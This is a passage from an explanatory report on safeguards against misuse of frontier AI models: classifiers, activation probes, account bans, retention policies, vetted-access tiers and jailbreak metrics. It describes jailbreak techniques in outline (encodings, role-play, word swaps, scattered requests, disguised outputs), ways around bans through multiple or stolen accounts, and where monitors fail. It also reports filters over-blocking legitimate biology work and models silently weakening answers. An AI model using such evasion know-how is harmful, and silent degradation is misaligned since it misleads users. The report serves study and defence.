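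Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that these results might overstate the method's robustness, because a stronger attack on the model's internal inputs succeeded every time. An API user couldn't carry out that attack. The results also come from two small models that are now old. Circuit breakers are still a good idea, but the evidence for them is thin. Their influence is easiest to see in later systems that read a model's internal states without trying to change them.

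### Constitutional Classifiers, from written rules to filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check the conversation without changing the model. They are trained AI systems, so in principle an attacker can fool them too. But a prompt that fools both the classifiers and the model is harder to find than one that fools only the model.

Anthropic starts by writing a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is as important as the forbidden one, because the filter learns from it not to react to every mention of a chemical.

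A version of Claude without refusal training then writes thousands of questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, including long prompts and conversations over several turns. Finally, it adds harmless questions written by contractors. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate fresh examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

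Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers. The input filter reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it asks for something forbidden or tries to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that probability passes a set threshold. Writing q(k) for the estimate after k tokens and y for the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Anthropic trains the output filter to minimise

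L = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, q(k))

where the sum runs over every position in the answer. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_text is a smaller term, weighted by λ, that keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. As training goes on, q(k) gradually changes from the estimate at one position to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, because a stopped answer can't restart.

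A filter that checks each token lets users read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a final check. It also makes up for the shallowness of refusal training, because it keeps checking the output after an attacker gets the model past its opening refusal.

### What the 2025 tests found

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different versions of the system, and readers can easily credit one version with the successes of both.

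In the long human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively, spending more than 3,000 hours (the company's central estimate was 4,720) and submitting 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. At full detail, the best participant got six answers, and only by combining several jailbreaks. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

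That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a less sensitive version that used less compute and focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the compute needed for each answer by 23.7%.

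Anthropic then challenged the public to make a filtered version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The successful approaches included encodings, role-play and swapping suspicious words for innocent ones, all known since 2023. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, but in normal use it could update them as attacks came in.

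So universal jailbreaks were still possible with the filters in place, but they took a lot of effort, at least for the people who tried. Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that most of the protection came from the filters. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Claude without any safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input filter cut it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model no longer gave a useful answer.

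Partial resistance can still matter a great deal if a project has many steps. Based on its most successful attacker, Anthropic assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needs detailed answers at ten steps would then have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them all. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find a missing answer elsewhere, so it illustrates why long projects are harder but doesn't estimate the risk.

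### The 2026 redesign

Further testing showed that some attacks got past filters that checked requests and answers separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material, so that the input filter missed it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question. These tricks made the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two worried Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's performance less.

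Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Disguised language is much easier to recognise next to the instructions for the disguise. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the previous pair, so Anthropic looked for ways to use it less often.

One way to reduce the compute used for filtering is to run every conversation through a lightweight filter and send only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more compute. A flag from the first filter leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so it can wrongly flag conversations quite often without annoying anyone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a customer on to a manager.

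The other was to make the first stage use almost no extra computation. As a model processes text, it produces internal states, which are numbers it would normally use once and discard. A probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. In Anthropic's example, based on a pair of Google models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that it doesn't react to a single odd word.

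In the final system, a probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a second stage. That stage bases the decision to block on a score that weights the probe at 55% and a separate exchange classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

A probe may also catch harmful requests that refusal training misses. In the role-play experiments described earlier, the internal signal of harm faded only where the answer began, so a probe that reads every token could detect it before that point. This won't work against jailbreaks that weaken the signal throughout.

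Anthropic tested each stage of the redesign with human attackers and eight forbidden questions. It counted a weakness as serious if an attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
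| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system is convincingly cheaper, at about one-fortieth the cost of the exchange classifier, and adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% fall implied by Anthropic's comparison of the new rate, 0.05%, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Anthropic's later measurement of the earlier design gave 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

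The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Bounty hunters spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. The same number of attempts should have found about four serious weaknesses if the new system were no better than the old pair of filters, but the difference could easily be luck. Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

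A probe fits only the model it was trained on, so developers need a new one for each release. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied how well such probes can work. They trained probes on 20 open-weight base models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each, and measured how often a probe ranked a pair of examples the wrong way round. With plenty of examples, the error E fell with the model's size N according to

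E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where A and α depend on the task and the family of models. In a test of telling true statements from false ones, α was 0.22 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed far fewer examples. The smallest needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the largest needed 240. The same pattern held when the task was to spot harmful requests inside known jailbreaks.

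If the pattern continues, monitoring a model's internals should get easier as models grow, whereas size alone has done little to improve their refusals. However, Wu and Wei used fixed sets of examples, and nobody adjusted prompts to fool the probes.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI and Google use similar designs. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers and later checks for abuse, and since GPT-5.6 it has also used classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect cyber misuse. Its biology filter has two stages, like Anthropic's, but the first stage checks only whether the conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of an attempt to get harmful help. A topic filter should be harder to fool, because hiding the subject of a long technical conversation is difficult, but it also sends every honest biologist's conversation to the second stage.

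OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. This takes some account of who is asking, which the prompt alone does not show.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's probes, with a focus on cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on very long ones, which is a serious problem because people use Gemini to read whole codebases. New probe designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle long conversations and deliberate attacks. As at Anthropic, the best results for the money came from pairing a probe with a slower check by a language model. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

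Google's business customers can add filters of their own. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a paid service that screens prompts and responses for jailbreaks and harmful content, and suggests using a second, cheaper Gemini model as another check. According to the software vendor Future AGI, the adjustable filters in Gemini 2.5 and later are off unless the customer turns them on. Such filters help a company protect its own product but do little when the customer is the attacker.

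The burden these systems place on honest users is hard to compare. Anthropic has published the cost, refusal rate and number of weaknesses found, all for the same filter. *Path to Astra* gives no false positive rate for OpenAI's filters and says only that they will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The system card says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but OpenAI measured this without the filters that customers face.

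### The safety margin

Every classifier of this kind produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic first capped the false positive rate on several collections of harmless questions, at between 0.5% and 5%, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

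The company was more cautious with Claude Fable 5. It greatly widened what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers are designed to block.

After the Amazon researchers' jailbreak led to the model's temporary suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier with a wider safety margin, which blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic has acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, the fix inconvenienced honest programmers while denying attackers very little.

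The margin was wider still in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable Claude model usually answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that without a crude filter, it would have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

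In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a better filter. With advice from experts, it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through.

That improvement shows that much of the original burden on honest users came from an imprecise filter, not from an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. It is less certain that this one did. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for harmful requests that either version missed.

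### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are malicious. The filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000 conversations. The chance that a blocked conversation is malicious is then

P(malicious | blocked) = 9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

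or about 1 in 560. The number of attackers is invented, and 0.05% is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged, so its true rate of false positives may be slightly lower. But the result hardly depends on how good the filter is at catching attackers. If it caught all ten, the share would rise only to 0.20%. For half of the blocked conversations to be malicious, the filter could make only nine mistakes in 10 million, an error rate about 550 times lower.

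A probe that flags 5.5% of traffic would pick out 550,000 of these 10 million conversations. That is far too many to block, but the two-stage design only sends them for a second check, which users would not notice. The 2025 prototype, with its refusal rate of 44%, would have blocked 4.4 million.

Whether stopping nine people justifies 5,000 false positives depends mostly on what the nine would have done. The false positives are easy to justify if the nine were seeking a weapon that could kill thousands, but not if they were planning petty fraud, which is one reason developers reserve their strictest filters for a few subjects. Blocking a request also doesn't necessarily stop the person who made it, since they can reword it and try again.

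A single block is also poor grounds for banning an account. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but less so than they would be if false positives were random, when a harmless user would have only a 1 in 4 million chance of getting two in two conversations. A toxicologist asks about toxins every day, and a filter that wrongly blocks one of those questions will probably block the next.

### Who bears the cost

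In practice, false positives fall on people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million conversations concern biology or chemistry, and that these include all the false positives. The 5,000 blocks then come out of 100,000 conversations, a rate of 5%. If the blocks were spread evenly across all users, the rate would be 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000, which few would mind. Anthropic saw signs of this uneven effect in 2025, when its classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

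Even after the August update, Fable 5 passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, yet the filter keeps its best model from researchers in those fields. Security staff face similar limits. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

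Both companies are setting up programmes that give approved professionals fuller access. These should help researchers at large institutions, who can easily show who they are and why they are asking. Students, independent researchers and people at small organisations will probably find this harder to show, even when their reasons are just as good.

The way a filter intervenes also affects honest users. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the model would give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Someone who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it, or conclude that their own idea was bad. Secrecy plausibly helps security,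 because an attacker who can't tell when a filter has acted will find it harder to test ways around it. But it also withholds that information from honest users, who far outnumber attackers.

Anthropic changed course, though a follow-up in Fortune (2026) reported that it would continue to downgrade some requests. It said this was to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI at America's expense and to enforce its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems. The second reason is commercial, which shows that defences built to stop dangerous misuse can also serve other purposes. Anthropic introduced a cybersecurity classifier at the end of June and promised to tell users whenever it blocked a request and passed it to another model.

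## What does keeping a model behind an API add?

A filter that stops 99.5% of attempts will still fail against most people who keep trying, if failed attempts have no consequences. A developer that runs the model on its own servers knows which account sent each request, so it can spot and block a user who repeatedly fails to get past the filter. It can also keep records, fix a weakness for every user at once, and set stricter safeguards for some customers than for others.

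### Retries and bans

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.5%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the filter hasn't improved.

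That holds only if the attacker can't open another account. With five accounts he gets 100 attempts and a 39% chance of success, with seven his odds are roughly even, and with 25 his chance is back to 92%. On average he would need ten or eleven accounts to succeed. If opening an account takes only an email address, that might take him an afternoon. If each one requires a different identity document and two days for approval, he would need about three weeks and ten or so forged or borrowed identities.

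A stolen account can be more useful to an intruder than a new one. A large company may send thousands of harmless requests an hour, which makes an intruder's attempts easy to miss. If the developer noticed the intruder after 100 attempts instead of 20, one stolen account would be as useful as five new ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the attempted misuse the company saw in mid-2026 involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

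Developers respond by trying to link an attacker's accounts. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. In the example, recognising a returning attacker after five attempts instead of 20 would raise the average number of accounts he needs to about 40.

These numbers are invented, and they don't account for a skilled attacker improving his chances by learning from his failures. The example also assumes that the developer notices every failure, but an attempt can fail without raising a flag.

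Real enforcement can be slower too. OpenAI says that if a company building products on its models repeatedly sends requests that reach a high risk threshold, it will return errors and email a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access. A week gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, but it also gives time to an attacker who controls the whole account. OpenAI can act faster against a single user of a company's product: it can delay an answer while it runs extra checks, and in clear cases it blocks the user completely.

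Users also keep any answers they received before being banned. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that some users got step-by-step guides that a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but the users still had the guides. OpenAI says it may also notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse, which would allow them to act against the person.

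Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. About 35,000 users appealed and 1,000 won, or roughly 3%. In the second half, it reversed 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, a similar share. These figures cover all violations, so they don't show how many banned users were attempting jailbreaks. The low reversal rate might mean that most bans were correct, or that innocent users struggle to prove they did nothing wrong.

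### Patterns across conversations

Some misuse is recognizable only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest administrator could have either conversation, or even both, but the two together look more like preparation for an attack.

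OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that attackers may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. A filter that reads one conversation at a time can't catch these patterns, however accurate it is. The automated attack of February 2026, described in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, beat two leading filters. But it raised so many flags that the developer would probably have banned an ordinary account, so the institute recommended monitoring traffic as a whole.

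In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) study how well monitors detect a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking steps. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some harmful and some not, and tested 17 monitoring set-ups on them. Given one harmful transcript of a split-up task and one harmless transcript, monitors that looked at the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

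The monitors were much worse at flagging harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completed the harm. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the passwords had been sent. The typical window for a split-up task was ten messages long, yet every monitor did poorly at placing its first flag within the window.

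The good result should also be discounted somewhat. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless conversations could wrongly flag a million of them. That might be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but it is far too many for banning accounts. An AI model also simulated most of the agents' work, and each task stayed within one transcript. Someone who spreads the steps over several accounts would presumably be harder to catch. For now, monitoring looks more useful for finding attackers afterwards than for stopping them during an attack.

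### Keeping records

To connect conversations, a developer has to store them or have the customer store them. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning the developer kept neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days' retention for all traffic on models of that strength. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

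Besides helping with slow attacks, records let staff search the past month for other people who used a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic also said the data would help it find and reduce false positives, which is important because Fable 5's filters are so cautious.

The privacy objection is serious, especially for banks, hospitals and law firms. They handle information that they have promised or are legally required to keep confidential, and if an AI company stores their prompts, that information could leak from one more place. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would not follow.

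OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on the customer's own systems, or stores it with OpenAI under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software examines related conversations together and tells OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff never see the content unless the customer chooses to share it. (Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.)

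Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic says the flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch him, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker. OpenAI's design suits that case better because OpenAI also gets an alert.

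Both systems address much of the objection, but software still reads the confidential material, and customers have to trust that it passes on no more than the company says. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim until the company published a technical paper, which it had planned for September. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers don't get this protection, because zero retention never applied to them.

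The transition has also left a gap in monitoring. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Until it was, eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already had zero retention could keep it, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the users with the fewest filters are therefore also monitored the least, and Anthropic has to rely mostly on having chosen them well.

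### Patches and bounties

When a developer finds a weakness in a model it hosts, it can change the filter once, and the fix then applies to every user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and about three weeks later had a new classifier ready for the Amazon researchers' technique. Simpler updates can be faster. For example, weekly retraining kept one detector up to date with the jailbreaks of 2023.

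A developer can patch only the weaknesses it knows about, so some companies pay people to report them. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants must give their affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

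A $50,000 reward may well persuade a hobbyist to report a jailbreak he would otherwise post online for nothing, though it probably won't tempt a gang that expects to earn millions from extortion. Reaching hobbyists matters because casual users rely on the prompts they post. Secrecy agreements help keep a technique from spreading before the developer fixes it, but they also make it harder for outsiders to learn how often people succeed in jailbreaking the model.

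### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A hosted service can run several models behind one chat window and choose which one answers. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. They did the same with suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. OpenAI also does this, and tells security customers on a help page that users may see a message that a fallback model has taken over a request to reduce the risk of cyber abuse.

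The main advantage of switching models instead of refusing is that a false positive inconveniences an honest user less. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That could be up to 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that its 2026 Constitutional Classifiers refused, though the comparison is rough because the first figure counts sessions and the second counts requests. Few customers would put up with refusals in one session out of 20, but a slightly worse answer is easier to accept, at least for people whose work doesn't depend on the best model.

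Rerouting denies an attacker only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8. He still gets whatever answer Opus 4.8 gives, which he could have had by choosing that model himself. Rerouting therefore works only if the weaker model, with its own safeguards, is safe enough to offer on its own. That condition will get harder to meet as fallback models improve, because a company that always falls back to its second-best model will eventually fall back to one as capable as Fable 5 was.

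### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

The same control over access lets a developer relax its safeguards for people it trusts. An application form and a few checks can give some evidence that a user is authorised, which a prompt can't. If the professionals whose requests cause most of the false positives move to a separate tier, the developer can keep the public filters strict while blocking fewer legitimate requests.

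Anthropic released its two best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. They share the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Most customers therefore lose very little by using Fable.

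Life scientists and security staff apply for Mythos through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work, and OpenAI has two under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Newer models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
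| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
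| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests | Also GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

The checks become stricter as the tiers go up. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access has to vouch for background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and prove that it does this kind of work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though in late 2026 Red Team Access decisions were running late because of high demand.

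Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference in all three tiers, and it can withdraw access at any time. Both companies warn that approved users will get some refusals. They also let an organisation give the extra access only to employees who need it, which reduces the number of accounts worth stealing.

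### Who gets left out

Selective access lets two or three companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in the security industry used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. A firm without approval may fall behind a rival that has it, however good its staff are.

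Small groups have the most to lose. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that researchers in small university labs often pay for a personal account and can't get business access for administrative or financial reasons. Another, who works on diabetes, reports that Astra pauses for an extra check at every turn and sometimes blocks harmless questions. A few angry posts don't show how common the problem is.

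The companies have answered part of this objection. Anthropic's lowest tier, which covers Mythos 5.2, accepts independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug hunters. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can apply for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. That still rules out a consultant who works alone. OpenAI is stricter with individuals, who can't apply for the tier with reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region.

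Another option is to give small defenders the model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a plan to build the model into existing security products, so that customers can find and patch their own vulnerabilities without a Mythos account. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. Building the model into products seems a good solution for routine defence, because a product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested patches is harder to misuse than a chat window. It is less useful to researchers with unusual questions, who need to direct the model themselves.

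### Identity checks and resellers

Checking identity also has limits. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the rules that require banks to know their customers. US law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, and "willful blindness" was no defence. Helton suggests that AI companies could come to face similar liability. The comparison is useful because criminals still get bank accounts despite these rules. Identity checks don't reveal what a customer intends, and an honest employee can lose his password or start helping attackers.

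The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individuals, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The company doesn't say on its help page whether it had wrongly approved anyone. Such errors are easier to correct on a hosted service because the company can withdraw access it gave by mistake.

Both companies add controls meant to make stolen credentials less useful. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. OpenAI requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber who connect through the API to register the internet addresses they use, so a thief with a valid key would also have to get into the customer's network.

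Resellers weaken account-level enforcement in a different way. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, thousands of people may reach the model through one account. The model's developer can't tell from the account alone which of them sent a harmful request, and banning the account would punish them all. OpenAI asks such companies to attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each user so that it can block one person, but it doesn't require this. It also reminds them that a block works only if they stop the user from opening a new account, so OpenAI's enforcement depends on how careful thousands of other businesses are.

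Both developers are much stricter about resale of the versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or sharing it with outside users. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI had already warned of limits on an earlier cyber model when customers used it through third-party platforms, where OpenAI could see less about who the users were and what they were doing. Anthropic lets approved firms serve clients if they get separate permission and the client neither directs the model nor sees its raw output. As of late 2026, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

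## How is resistance measured, and how strong is it now?

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak for either. The two groups used different kinds of attack, so their results don't contradict each other. Published figures on jailbreaks often seem to conflict for reasons like this. Most measure the share of attacks that succeed, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the money it takes to find one.

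### The share of attacks that succeed

Attack success rate is the most common measure because it takes little effort to measure and lets testers compare many models on the same requests. The result depends on what testers count, such as attempts or people. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people in the security company's public red-teaming. Of those attempts, 2.8% got past a model's safeguards, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once.

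An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of attempts across 100 questions. If it always works on 20 of the questions and never on the rest, an attacker who tries each question ten times still gets only 20 answers. If it has a 20% chance on every question, and the tries are independent, he gets about 89, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. An attack with a low average can therefore be nearly as useful as a universal jailbreak to someone willing to retry.

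The choice of requests can greatly change how models compare. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from copyright infringement to malware. Under the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on every model, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time, about twice Fable 5's rate of 2.7%. On cybersecurity requests alone, Opus 4.8's rate was 9.2%, more than thirty times Fable 5's 0.3%.

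Tests that use only direct requests are nearly useless for measuring jailbreak resistance. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when they exploited the shallowness of its refusals.

### Willing but useless answers

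Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. Early graders often checked little more than whether the tested model had refused. They could therefore count a jailbreak as successful even if the model answered a request for a weapon design with only an enthusiastic opening and a page of unhelpful generalities.

In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to avoid overstating how well jailbreaks work. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. The researchers found that earlier graders had made many jailbreaks look much more effective than they were.

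Timm and colleagues used a similar but stricter grader. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for detail.

To check the grader, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader's labels matched theirs 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, so it largely avoided the old problem of scoring useless answers as successes. But it missed 23.6% of the real successes.

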